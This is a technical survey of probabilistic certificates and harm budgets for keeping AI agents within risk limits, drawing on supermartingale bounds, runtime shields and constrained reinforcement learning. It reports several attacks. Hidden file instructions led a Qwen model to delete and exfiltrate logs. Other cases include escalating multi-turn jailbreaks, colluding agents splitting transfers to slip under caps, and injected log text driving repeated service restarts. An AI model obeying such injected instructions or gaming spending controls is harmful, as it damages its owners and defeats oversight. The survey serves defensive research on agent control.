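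Suppose an agent starts with 100 euros of exposure, and each day the exposure either doubles or drops to zero, with equal probability. The exposure reaches 800 euros only if it doubles on each of the first three days, which happens in one run in eight. An auditor who looks only on day ten would find exposure in one run in 1,024. Markov's inequality limits the chance of 800 euros or more on any one day to 1/8, but adding this limit over ten days gives more than 100%.

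Ville's inequality, from 1939, covers all days together. If M is a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at M_0, then

P(M_t ≥ u for some t) ≤ M_0/u.

In the example, this bound is 100/800, which is exactly the true value of 1/8. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) points out that the bound is strictly stronger than Markov's inequality, which gives the same kind of limit for only a single time.

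*SCARCE* (2026) gives a short version of the proof, which stops the process when it first reaches u. Stopping cannot raise the mean of a supermartingale, so after N steps the mean of the stopped process is still at most M_0. The stopped process is at least u in every run that has reached u by then, and at least zero in every other run. So u times the chance of having reached u by step N is at most M_0. This holds for every N, so it also holds for the whole run.

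For the ten jobs, Y_t is the harm so far plus 4 units for each job left. An overseer who stops the agent as soon as Y_t reaches 400 will stop at most one run in ten, and doesn't have to decide in advance when to check. Monitoring by betting relies on the same inequality.

The inequality requires a single process that runs through all times. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) warns against applying it to a collection of quantities, each valid only at its own time. An agent's overseer would make this mistake if they chose a new potential function every day to fit that day's state and then treated the daily values as one supermartingale.

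### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program makes some of its choices at random. The expected-potential method finds potentials for such programs automatically. Wang, Hoffmann and Reps (2020), in *Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs*, explain it with a random walk. A variable x starts at 0, and the program repeatedly adds a random number between −1 and 2, with all values equally likely, until x reaches a target d. The program's cost is the number of additions.

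The potential is 2(d − x) + 4. Each step moves x forward by 1/2 on average, so it lowers the potential by 1 on average. The expected number of steps is therefore at most the starting potential, 2d + 4. The 4 keeps the potential from going negative, since the last step can carry x past the target by up to 2, which would make 2(d − x) as low as −4. For d = 100, the bound is 204 steps, at most 4 more than the true mean, which is at least 200.

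The method works backwards through the program, adding the cost of each line and averaging at each random draw. The analyser writes the potential as a formula with unknown coefficients. It then expresses the requirement that the potential cover every line's cost as linear inequalities, and a standard linear-programming solver finds coefficients that satisfy them.

A good bound on the mean can still give a poor bound on the tail. For the walk with d = 100, Markov's inequality limits the chance of 400 steps or more to 51%. Wang, Hoffmann and Reps extend the potential to also track the mean of the squared cost, which lets them bound the variance, a measure of how widely the cost spreads around its mean, by 22d + 28. Cantelli's inequality uses the variance and lowers the 51% to 5.5%. For d = 1,000 and 4,000 steps or more, Cantelli's inequality gives 0.55%, while Markov's still gives about 50%.

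How much Cantelli's inequality lowers the limit on the chance of harm depends on how many independent chances of harm there are. With the ten jobs, it only lowers the limit for 400 units from 10% to 8.4%, because a single accident accounts for so much of the total harm. With 1,000 jobs, the expected total is 4,000 units, and the limit on the chance of reaching 8,000 falls from 50% to 6.9%. The 6.9% limit would not hold if an opponent could make one accident trigger others, even if every attempt kept its expected harm of 3 units, because the calculation adds up the variances of the jobs, treating them as independent.

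Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues also allow for choices that neither the program nor chance determines. They assign these to a scheduler, which picks the next step based on the history of the run. Their version of the potential, a cost supermartingale, must be zero when the program ends. At every earlier point, it must be at least the present cost plus its expected next value, for every option the scheduler could pick.

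One of their examples is Bitcoin mining. Each round costs the miner 1 unit of electricity and gives a 0.0005 probability of solving a puzzle. In 99% of the rounds where the miner solves it, nobody else has, and the miner earns 5,000 units. In the other 1%, the scheduler decides who gets the reward. If the scheduler always decides against the miner, the expected reward is 2.475 units a round, so the expected cost is −1.475. If it always decides for the miner, the expected cost is −1.5. A miner who can pay for 100 rounds therefore has an expected cost of at most −147.5, which is a profit of at least 147.5 units, compared with 150 if the scheduler always decides for the miner.

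### Why negative costs can break the argument

The mining example has a fixed number of rounds. Without such a limit, negative costs can make the method give a false bound. Wang, Hoffmann and Reps (2021), in *Expected-Cost Analysis for Probabilistic Programs and Semantics-Level Adaption of Optional Stopping Theorems*, describe a walk that is equally likely to move up by one, at a cost of 1, or down by one, at a cost of −1. The program stops when the walk reaches N, and the total cost is always N.

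If the potential is N − 1 until the program stops and zero afterwards, every step meets the condition, because the expected cost of a step is zero and the potential never rises. The method then gives an upper bound of N − 1, which is wrong. A potential of zero everywhere also meets the condition, and would lead to the false conclusion that the expected cost is zero.

An agent might bet one euro at a time on a fair coin until it is down 10 euros. After any fixed number of bets, its expected loss is zero, because the unfinished runs have won enough on average to balance the 10 euros lost in each finished run. But the unfinished runs will also end with a loss of 10 euros, so the expected final loss is 10 euros, not zero. A certificate for net harm, which subtracts profits from losses, can fail in this way if the run has no fixed end.

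The optional stopping theorem gives conditions under which the bound on the mean holds at the moment a run stops. Any one of these is enough:

- The number of steps has a fixed limit.
- The mean number of steps is finite, and no step changes Y by more than a fixed amount.
- The run is certain to stop, and Y stays within fixed limits until then.

The fair walk meets none of these conditions. It is certain to stop, but its mean number of steps is infinite and its running cost can fall without limit. Wang, Hoffmann and Reps trace the failure to runs that have not yet ended. For the bound to hold, the chance that a run is still going, multiplied by the average gap between its potential and its remaining cost, must shrink to zero as the number of steps grows. If harm and potential are never negative, the upper bound holds without any of these conditions.

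Lower bounds are riskier even if no cost is negative. In another example by the same three researchers, a loop continues with probability 1/2 at each step and costs 1 each time it continues, so its expected cost is 1. The potential 2^x passes the test for a lower bound whatever the starting value of x, although x has no effect on the cost. With x = 10, the method would give a lower bound of 1,024 on the expected cost. To prove that an agent does at least a certain amount of harm, an auditor therefore also needs a stopping condition.

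Ville's inequality also requires a lower limit. The fair walk has none. It starts at 0 and reaches any level with probability 1, so the bound M_0/u cannot hold for it. A known lower limit fixes this, as it does for a negative potential. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) studies lower limits that move over time.

### Reachability certificates for agents that use tools

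These methods need a program whose text and probabilities are known. A language model has neither in a usable form, and its owner may replace it within months. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, avoid modelling it. They put a filter, which they call a shield, between the agent and its tools, and bound the chance that any agent behind the shield, even a malicious one, reaches an unsafe state within T steps.

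The first step is to reduce the transcript to a few yes-or-no facts. In the file-system test, these facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, may write there, has confirmation for the change, and has already issued a destructive call. Each combination of answers is one abstract state, and the shield lists the actions allowed in it. Halting, which hands control to a human and counts as safe, is always allowed.

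Let V_k(s) be the highest chance of harm that any sequence of allowed actions can produce within k steps from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a halt. Otherwise, it is the largest expected value of V_{k−1} in the next state, over all allowed actions. No allowed action can raise the expected value of V, so V is a potential, and V_T at the start bounds the chance of harm over the whole T-step task. If the worst allowed action leads to harm with probability 1% and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, V is 1% with one step left and 9.6% with ten.

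The transition probabilities come from logs of earlier runs, which raises two problems. The agent chose what to try in light of earlier results, so the number of observations of each action depends on the outcomes. Baheri and Wei fix a number n for each pair of state and action before they look at the logs, and use exactly the first n outcomes. The estimates also contain sampling error. The true probabilities for a pair may differ from the observed frequencies by at most

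β = √((2/n) · ln((2^k − 2)R/δ)),

where the difference is the sum of the gaps over all outcomes, k is the number of possible outcomes, R the number of pairs, and δ the chance that any of these limits is wrong. (The k here is not the number of steps.) With 10,000 observations, three possible outcomes, 100 pairs and δ = 5%, β is 0.043. The calculation then moves up to half of this, about 2.2 percentage points, from the safest outcome to the most dangerous. With 100 observations it moves up to 21.7 points. A pair with fewer than n observations gets no credit for its data, and the calculation assumes the worst outcome on its list.

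The bound held in every test where the researchers could check it. The first tests used a grid of 49 cells with an unsafe block in the middle, where each move had a 16% chance of slipping and a task lasted 16 steps. The researchers built 100 shields from independent sets of 12,000 logged episodes. The certified risk averaged 7.4%, under a limit of 10%, while the exact worst-case risk averaged 0.8% and never exceeded the certified risk for any shield. The bound also held for 100 shields built from 2,500 episodes each. However, the method's caution restricts what the agent can do. In one detailed test, the shield blocked about half of all state-action pairs, compared with a quarter if the method could have used all the logged data.

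In the file-system test, the logs contained only normal work by a competent agent, with no harmful sequences. One shield treated the observed frequencies as exact probabilities and certified zero risk, but an adversary caused harm despite it every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treated untried actions as uncertain and blocked those that could lead to harm, which made up 4.2% of state-action pairs.

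They then put seven controllers behind this shield for 150 episodes each: the scripted agent and six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of small open-weight language models. In 39 of each controller's episodes, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. None of the 1,050 episodes with the shield ended in harm, whereas without it between 0% and 84.7% of a controller's episodes did. Without the shield, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, followed the hidden instructions and caused harm in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. It completed about 55% of its tasks with or without the shield. One 3-billion-parameter version completed 38.7% of its tasks with the shield, up from 3.3%, because after a blocked call it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

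The certificate still holds when hidden instructions redirect the agent, because they only change what the agent tries to do, and the bound already covers the worst choice of allowed actions. It can fail if an opponent changes the environment. The proof requires that the probabilities of the next abstract state depend only on the current abstract state and the action, and stay the same no matter who is acting. It also requires a complete list of possible outcomes. If a "delete" call is harmless in one folder and disastrous in another, the state or the action must specify the folder.

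Baheri and Wei calculate how much a small error in the first of these assumptions can raise the bound. If the probabilities vary by at most η with the hidden part of the history, the bound rises by at most Tη/2. With ten steps and η = 0.01, this is 5 percentage points, which would use up the 5% limit of the file-system test. When they deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, their check of the logs detected the problem, with 4 of 7 testable pairs showing dependence on the past. But the check can only examine situations that occur in the logs, and they stress that it can refute a choice of facts but cannot certify one.

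The certificate also covers only one task of T steps, and the risk compounds over further tasks. A risk of 5% per task can reach 99.4% over 100 tasks.

### Safety persistence in long conversations

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studies a different danger, in which a user leads a chatbot step by step towards harmful answers. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever happened in earlier turns, the usual method of multiplying the per-turn bounds guarantees only that all k turns are safe with probability at least p^k.

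One approach represents the conversation as a point in space and defines its safety margin as the distance to the nearest unsafe point. A system has safety persistence if, from every safe point and for any user behavior within set limits, the next turn has a probability of at least β of both being safe and keeping at least a fixed share of the margin. The probability that k turns are all safe is then at least β^k. The proof multiplies the conditional probabilities turn by turn, and the margin never reaches zero because each turn keeps a fixed share of it.

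This is an improvement only if β is larger than p. But β is the chance that a turn is safe and also keeps enough margin, so it can't exceed the true worst-case chance that the turn is safe. Persistence therefore gives a better bound only if p was underestimated. For LLaMA-2, one of the models tested, the estimates were 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, which raises the five-turn bound from 29% to 31%.

The researchers get a larger gain by grouping similar conversations into clusters. Suppose a turn is safe with probability 0.98 if the conversation stays in its cluster and 0.7 if it moves to another. Over 20 turns with three moves, the bound on the probability that every turn is safe is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or 24%. A probability of 0.9 for every turn would give 12%.

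They tested six models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows lower bounds on the chance that every turn is safe and the share of 100 trials that stayed safe under an attack that escalates from harmless questions to a harmful request.

| Model | p^k, 5 turns | Combined bound, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Combined bound, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 29% | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
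| Vicuna-7B | 22% | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33% | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35% | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 42% | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |

The observed figures are all above the bounds, but this is weak evidence for the certificate. The formal guarantee covers only small changes to the wording of a message, up to five characters in the tests, so it does not cover the escalating attack. Liu and colleagues also used fixed templates for that attack, which they describe as weaker than the original version, where a language model adapts to the answers. A stronger attacker could push the observed figures below the bounds.

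The estimate of β is a bigger weakness. The definition requires β to hold from every safe point, including points next to the unsafe region, but the researchers estimate it from 100 sampled cases per cluster. A sample average is weak evidence about the worst point, which is where an adaptive adversary would steer the conversation. The researchers also derive persistence from assumptions about how smoothly the system responds, but only for points at least a set distance from the unsafe region. A conversation that keeps 90% of its margin each turn has 0.5% of its original margin left after 50 turns, so it may soon be closer than that distance.

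Liu and colleagues also prove that no bound better than p^k holds for every system. They construct a system that keeps no memory between turns and is safe with probability p on each turn, whatever the user writes, so its chance of staying safe for k turns is exactly p^k. They conclude that guaranteeing slower than exponential decay requires extra structure, such as persistence. Yet β^k also decays exponentially for any β below 1. With β = 0.98, it falls to 82% after 10 turns and 13% after 100. Persistence does not make later turns safer than earlier ones, so it cannot provide the shrinking risk per turn that an endless conversation would need.

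## Harm budgets checked before each action

A harm budget works like the prepaid card, but it also covers actions that do not spend money. A ledger outside the agent starts with a balance of B. Before action t, a trusted service assigns the action a charge c_t, an upper estimate of the harm it can do. If the balance covers the charge, the ledger deducts it and allows the action; otherwise, the ledger blocks the action.

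The ledger never gives out more than B in total. If no permitted action does more harm than its charge, then

H_T ≤ c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T ≤ B for every T,

where a blocked action counts as zero harm and zero charge. In the terms of amortised analysis, the balance is the potential, and the amortised charge h_t − c_t is never positive. This is a path limit, and the proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions. With a budget of 1,000 euros, an agent might make one change with a charge of 600 euros and another with a charge of 300. The ledger would block a third with a charge of 200 but still allow one with a charge of 80.

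Whether blocking an action counts as harmless depends on the baseline used to measure harm. An agent that stops halfway through a payroll run, for example, leaves people unpaid. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) therefore specifies in advance what the system does in place of a blocked action. It logs a destructive command without running it, and turns a large refund into a draft for a human to approve. In a live test, three language models proposed changes to a database through this system, which prevented all real losses when given a small budget. The models differed in how many more actions they proposed after a first refusal.

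### Reserving the charge first

The ledger has to deduct the charge before the action. If two agents share a balance of 100 euros and check it at the same moment, they may both see enough for an 80-euro charge and together spend 160. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this with agents that shared a budget for language model calls. The agents overspent in all 30 runs with an ordinary shared counter, but never with a counter that only one agent at a time could read and change. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from 2023 to 2026. These come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs across independent projects, but not how common it is.

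Reserving an upper estimate sets aside more of the budget than the agent uses. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost of a call on average, with a median of 2.5. Counting the words with the provider's own software brought the ratio close to 1 but added about one to two seconds per call. For reasoning models, the method gives no upper limit, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the cap on the answer's length does not cover. A reliable upper estimate can be hard to get even for a service with a published price list.

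Once the outcome is clear, the ledger can replace the charge with the actual harm. If an action had a charge of 300 euros and did 40 euros of harm, the ledger returns 260 euros to the balance. The limit still holds, because the ledger always covers the harm so far plus all open reservations. The limit fails if the ledger returns money too early, for example when a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an operating layer for agents that releases a reservation in full only if the operation definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, the layer charges the maximum.

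### The irreversibility budget

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes such a ledger for whole fleets of agents. The charge for an action is a chosen quantile of its residual loss, which is the loss left after any refunds or recoveries. At the 95% quantile, the actual loss is no more than the charge in 95% of cases.

In the simulation, a firm recovers a random share of the price of each purchase. It loses 25% of the price on average and at most 52% in 95% of cases, so the charge against the budget is 52% of the price. A $15,000 order therefore has a charge of $7,800 and an expected loss of $3,750. A draft order that the firm can still cancel should have a much smaller charge, and a signed long-term contract a much larger one. If losses have no common unit, the charge can be a list of numbers, such as one for money and one for lost data.

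The system reserves a charge before each action and confirms it when the action takes effect. If the agent abandons the action, or a later step reverses it, the system cancels the charge and returns it to the budget.

The budgets are nested. Each agent has a budget, and so do its workflow and the tenant (the customer who owns the whole fleet). An action must fit within all three budgets. The system checks them and reserves the action's charge in a single step, so no other agent can use that amount between the check and the reservation. If the agent has 15,000 dollars left, its workflow 6,000 and the tenant 90,000, the system blocks an order with a charge of 7,800 dollars because it exceeds the workflow's remaining budget.

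A trusted registry, not the agent, determines how much each action is charged against the harm budget. The registry classifies the action from the tool and the request, so a hijacked agent cannot pass off a final transfer as refundable. If the registry does not recognise an action, it applies the highest charge among the types that fit. A human authority can approve an action that exceeds the budget, but the charge then goes to a separate, audited allowance and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged.

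### Fifty agents and one price alert

The simulation has 50 purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to 50,000 dollars within a rate limit. The firm that owns them tolerates a loss of 250,000 dollars per trading day, which lasts 1,000 steps. Each agent normally places an order with probability 0.05% per step, but an alert about rising prices raises this to 5% for 50 steps. That makes about 24 orders in the quiet part of the day and 125 during the alert. The median order is about 15,000 dollars. Although no single order breaks a rule, if the firm loses a quarter of each order's value, 149 orders of this size cost it about 560,000 dollars, more than twice the daily loss it tolerates.

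Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times. When each order was checked only on its own, the fleet exceeded its limit every time, and the average loss was 2.4 times the limit. With the shared budget, the fleet never exceeded the limit, so the chance of doing so is below 1.3% with 95% confidence. The average loss was 0.48 times the limit, because the budget is charged 52% of each order while the average loss is 25%, so a fully spent budget corresponds to an average loss of 25/52 of the limit.

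If the limit stays the same as the fleet grows, the gap between checking each order and using the shared budget widens. Checks on each order are enough for ten agents, but the average loss reaches 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times the limit, or about $12 million, with 1,000. With the shared budget, the average loss stays near 0.48 times the limit at every fleet size.

Agents can also get around a cap on single orders by splitting a large order into smaller ones. In one test, colluding agents broke up a transfer of 1.5 million dollars into pieces below the cap. The checks on each order let all of it through, and the fleet's average loss rose to 3.9 times the limit. The shared budget let through 459,000 dollars. The size of the pieces made no difference, because the charge against the budget is proportional to the value. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the attackers'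 share to 200,000 dollars.

Exempting small amounts would reopen this gap. Chen's gate charges nothing for payments below a fixed cap, and by itself that rule would let an agent make any number of them. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say the gate defends against splitting within a single agent's run but keeps no balance across agents. Chen's theorem on tolls likewise covers splitting only within one account, so the contract has to stop an operator from spreading an action over several accounts, for example by treating all companies under common control as one.

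A circuit breaker, which stops the fleet once observed losses reach the limit, is a weaker safeguard because an action has already taken effect by the time its loss is observed. In the simulation, the average loss was 1.03 times the limit if the breaker detected each loss immediately, and 2.2 times the limit if it detected losses 50 steps late.

The drawback of the shared budget is lost work. It permitted all ordinary orders before the alert but only 14% of those during it. Half the budget was enough for 93% of ordinary orders, but after the alert the budget was used up, and the agents could buy almost nothing until the next day. Letting a human authority approve up to 50 more orders a day raised the share of permitted orders after the alert to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure that somebody had knowingly accepted.

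Since the average loss is 0.48 of the limit, an owner may want to set the budget higher than the limit. If the budget were twice the limit and fully spent, the average loss would still be just within the limit, but up to 33% of runs exceeded it. Charging actions more accurately is a safer way to permit more work. With a mix of refundable and final purchases, a budget with a separate charge for each type permitted 1.8 times as much business as one that charged every order its full price.

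### Declared charges and real losses

The ledger can guarantee only that the declared charges stay within the budget. This guarantee requires authenticated agents and a single consistent record, but not correct prices. If the prices are wrong, the real loss can exceed the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways prices can be wrong.

| Prices | Runs in which the real loss exceeded the limit |
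|---|---|
| Correct | 0% |
| Half the correct charge | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers priced as refundable | 77% |
| Alert also cuts the average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| Same, with new prices after 5 steps | 39% |
| Same, with new prices after 10 steps | no better than without new prices |

Deducting too little from the harm budget for each action is more dangerous than deducting too much, because nobody notices the error until the losses arrive. At four times the correct deduction, the fleet could carry out only 5% of proposed purchases by value, but an owner would soon notice and correct this.

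A correct 95% charge is still too low for one order in 20, so the chance that every loss stays within its charge over 30 independent orders is only 21%. The simulated fleet stays within its limit because low losses on some orders offset high losses on others. Chen proves that if all charges are high enough at once with probability 1 − δ, the true total for the permitted actions is within the budget with at least that probability. This guarantee does not rely on losses offsetting each other. For 30 orders and δ = 5%, one way to meet its condition is to divide the 5% among the orders, which raises the charge from 52% to 74% of the price. The same budget then covers orders worth about 338,000 dollars instead of 481,000.

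Losses no longer average out when they share a cause. If the alert reduces the average recovery to 25%, the firm loses 75% of each order on average. If such orders filled the budget, each charged at 52% of its price, the average loss would be 1.44 times the limit, yet the ledger would show no overdraft. If the firm recovered nothing, the loss would be 481,000 dollars, nearly twice the limit. That figure is a path limit even if the recovery rates are wrong, because the firm can't lose more than the price of each purchase. Many other actions, such as publishing private data, have no such maximum loss.

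Shared causes seem to be common. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, agents working on different tasks met the same malicious instruction in a shared resource. On average, 84% of the runs that shared an instruction led to the same outside action, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. These were separate runs grouped afterwards rather than a real fleet, and the instructions were all attacks. Still, the results contradict the assumption behind simple addition of charges, that agents fail independently.

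Prices can also become wrong because the agent reacts to them. If a job can be done in 100 ways, each with a true expected loss of 100 euros, the pricing service might have an independent 5% chance of pricing each one at only 10 euros. An agent that always picks the cheapest option will then pick an underpriced one 99.4% of the time. Nearly every action taken is underpriced, even though about 95% of the options are priced correctly. Chen warns that some standard statistical methods for setting upper limits stop being valid if the agent's choices depend on those limits. The prices therefore need conditional validity, just as probabilities of catastrophe do.

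### Refilled budgets

The simulated owner's limit applies to one trading day. If the budget refills every day, it limits the rate of harm but not the total. At 250,000 dollars a day, it would permit about 91 million dollars of harm a year.

How the budget refills also matters. If it resets at midnight, a fleet can spend $250,000 shortly before midnight and another $250,000 shortly after. A rolling window, which always covers the last 24 hours, prevents this but allows the same yearly total. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated an attack that spread its actions over three periods, resets let 72% of it through. They also tried a single budget for the whole time, set at 1.5 times the limit, but it either shut down ordinary work or made no difference.

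To put a fixed ceiling on total harm, at least one budget must never refill, or its refills must have a finite sum. If a fleet has a lifetime budget of 1 million dollars and uses its full daily budget of 250,000 dollars, it has to stop after four days. If the daily budget instead starts at 250,000 dollars and halves each day, total harm can never exceed 500,000 dollars. Either way, the owner eventually has to decide whether to let the agents continue. Returning the unused part of a reservation does not count as a refill, because it never lets the actual harm exceed the original budget.

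A budget that grows whenever the agent reaches it does not set a firm limit. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) sets limits for whole tasks because permitted actions can add up to harm. In its example, malicious text in a log gets an agent to restart a service repeatedly, which keeps the service offline even though each restart is permitted. Limits from the user's request, such as at most three emails, are fixed. The system also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed, each at the 95th percentile of earlier normal runs. When an agent reaches a threshold, the system prompts it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. After six increases, a threshold of 20 calls becomes 227.

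This interrupts attacks without blocking unusual but legitimate work. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks, and to 1.4% or less on the other three. But only the fixed limits provide a guarantee, and they depend on a language model having read the user's request correctly.

### Agents that plan with their balance

A ledger can enforce a limit even when the agent has no information about that limit, but the agent may then use its budget badly. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied agents that treat the remaining budget as part of the state and plan accordingly.

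*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, by Castellano, Min and colleagues, shows why the remaining budget matters, using a problem with two moves. Moving left earns a reward but does one unit of damage, and moving right ends the run. With a damage budget of three, the best plan is to move left three times and then right. A policy based only on the agent's position cannot do this, because the agent is in the same position before the first move and the fourth. If the policy moves left with probability 1/2, one run in 16 exceeds the budget. Any probability above zero leaves some chance of exceeding it, so the only safe policy of this kind never moves left and earns nothing.

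Counting steps solves this problem only if the harm does not depend on chance. Suppose an agent has a harm budget of 100 euros and must first move a database, which has a 50% chance of doing 100 euros of harm and otherwise does none. It can then take a shortcut that is worth 1,000 euros but does 100 euros of harm. An agent that knows how much of its budget is left takes the shortcut only if the move did no harm, so it earns 500 euros on average and never exceeds the budget. An agent that knows only which step it is on must either give up the shortcut or risk 200 euros of harm. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove that policies with no memory of past costs can be arbitrarily far from the best, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

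A ledger would make up for the missing knowledge here by blocking the shortcut when necessary. It can't make up for that knowledge if an action leads to a situation the agent can't leave without risking more harm. Suppose each step of a server upgrade may do one unit of harm. After the first step, the agent needs one more step to undo the upgrade or two more to finish it. With a balance of one, a simple ledger allows the first step. If that step does harm, the balance drops to zero, and the ledger blocks the agent from either undoing or finishing the upgrade, so the server stays half upgraded.

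Castellano and colleagues avoid this by calculating the smallest budget k* with which each action is safe. If each step does either no damage or one unit, then

k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [d(s, a, s′) + min over next actions a′ of k*(s′, a′)],

where d is 1 if damage is possible on the way to s′ and 0 otherwise. The agent may take an action only if its balance is at least k*. In the upgrade example, undoing needs a budget of one and finishing needs two, so the first step needs 1 + 1 = 2, and an agent with a balance of one does not start.

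The formula depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. Wrong probabilities don't affect it, but a single possible outcome missing from the list can invalidate it. It is also very conservative, because it counts a one-in-a-billion chance of damage the same as certain damage. If every action could conceivably do damage, no finite budget is enough for an endless run.

Most research on constrained reinforcement learning limits the expected cost, which still permits single unsafe actions. To prevent these, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining budget and the number of steps left into a limit on the next action. The simplest such rule would divide the budget by the steps. With 1,000 euros and 100 steps left, it would allow 10 euros for the next step. This keeps the total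 within the budget but blocks a useful 50-euro action that the budget could easily cover.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) trains agents to stay within the budget in every run. The method adds the remaining budget to the state and makes the penalty infinite once that budget is negative. A policy with a finite expected penalty therefore exceeds the budget with probability zero. The method changes only the training environment, so it works with almost any learning algorithm.

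In practice, the penalty must be finite, which makes the guarantee approximate. Sootla and colleagues used three common algorithms to train agents to swing up a pendulum, then tested five trained policies per algorithm, with 100 runs for each policy. With their method, every run stayed within the budget, whereas methods that limit the average cost exceeded it in some runs. Even from 500 runs without a violation, we can conclude only with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.6%. In a harder test with simulated robots, a few runs exceeded the budget. In another test, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but values of 10,000 and more increased them again, probably because of numerical problems. The agents also exceed the budget while they are still learning, so a real system would need a ledger that blocks actions that would exceed it.

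Removing the balance from the state made the agents too cautious on a task with a double pendulum. They left much of the budget unused and performed worse.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) presents a method that learns from recorded data which actions leave enough budget for the rest of the task, and tests it on ship traffic in the Singapore Strait. The method's guarantee covers the expected cost. The paper notes that when outcomes are random, subtracting past costs from the budget is not enough to provide this guarantee. For example, an action that costs either nothing or 10 euros, with equal probability, has an expected cost of 5 euros and fits a budget of 6. But if it costs 10 euros, the balance is −4 euros and no further action is permitted. The method therefore tracks a different quantity when outcomes are random.

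Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study agents that never stop and must keep their average cost within a limit. They record the total excess cost so far in the agent's state and reduce its reward by any increase in a potential function of that excess. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate potentials cancel, as in amortised analysis. With high probability, the total excess over T steps grows roughly like √T. The average excess per step therefore tends to zero, but a run 100 times longer can have about ten times the total excess.

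### Why finding the best plan can be hard

An agent that can always stop without doing harm can easily keep within a harm budget, but getting the most value out of that budget can be much harder. Suppose the budget is 10 units and three jobs arrive in sequence. The first does 6 units of harm and is worth 60 euros, and the other two each do 5 units and are worth 50 euros. A rule that allows any job that fits within the remaining budget would allow the first job and block the other two, so the agent would earn 60 euros. If it had declined the first job and done the other two, it would have earned 100.

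This is the knapsack problem: choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. McMahan and Zhu use it to prove that finding the best policy under a path limit is NP-hard, even with a single state, two actions and no randomness. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time. With two separate budgets, such as one for money and one for injuries, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard. An agent that can always halt harmlessly can respect both by halting, so this second result matters mainly where stopping is itself harmful or the agent has to reach a goal.

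These results concern the worst case. If harms are whole numbers of euros and the budget is 1,000 euros, there are only 1,001 possible balances, and a computer can calculate the best action for each. McMahan and Zhu also round costs to reduce the number of balances. Rounding each of 1,000 costs down by up to 1 euro can make a plan exceed its budget by up to 1,000 euros. Planning with a budget 1,000 euros smaller prevents this, but the plan may be worth much less, because even a tiny cut in the budget can rule out a valuable action. On one test problem, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximate one took two seconds for 100 steps.

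Later work narrowed the gap. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that keeps strictly to a single budget and comes as close to the best value as desired. It handles limits on the expected cost and on the cost of every run, but not limits on the probability of exceeding the budget. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) also handles those by letting the policy exceed its limit by a small amount ε, and proves that no efficient algorithm can do better unless P = NP. An owner can allow for this by setting the limit ε lower, which again gives up some value.

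All these algorithms need a complete list of states and of what each action can do in each state. Nobody has such a list for an agent that writes emails and runs code. The agent's owner can still show it how much of the harm budget is left and reserve enough to undo whatever it starts.

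## Dividing a small probability of catastrophe among many actions

A harm budget works for losses that somebody can price and pay for. No payment makes up for a death, or for medical records that an agent has irreversibly made public. For catastrophes like these, an owner can instead keep the probability that one ever happens at or below a small figure δ, such as 1%. The ledger works as before but holds probability instead of money. Its balance starts at δ, and each action subtracts an allowance, which is an upper limit on that action's probability of catastrophe, fixed before the agent acts.

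*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes a check that lets an agent act only if the action is safe under every plausible reading of the agent's memory and other evidence. With a target risk of 5% per decision, 2.6% of the episodes in their simulator ended in an unsafe action. The risk compounds over many decisions, so Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among them.

### The probability-budget theorem

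Let a_i be the allowance for action i. Suppose that:

1. Given the whole history before action i, including the reasons for choosing it, the probability that it causes a catastrophe is at most a_i.
2. The allowances add up to at most δ in every run that can occur.

Then the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is at most δ.

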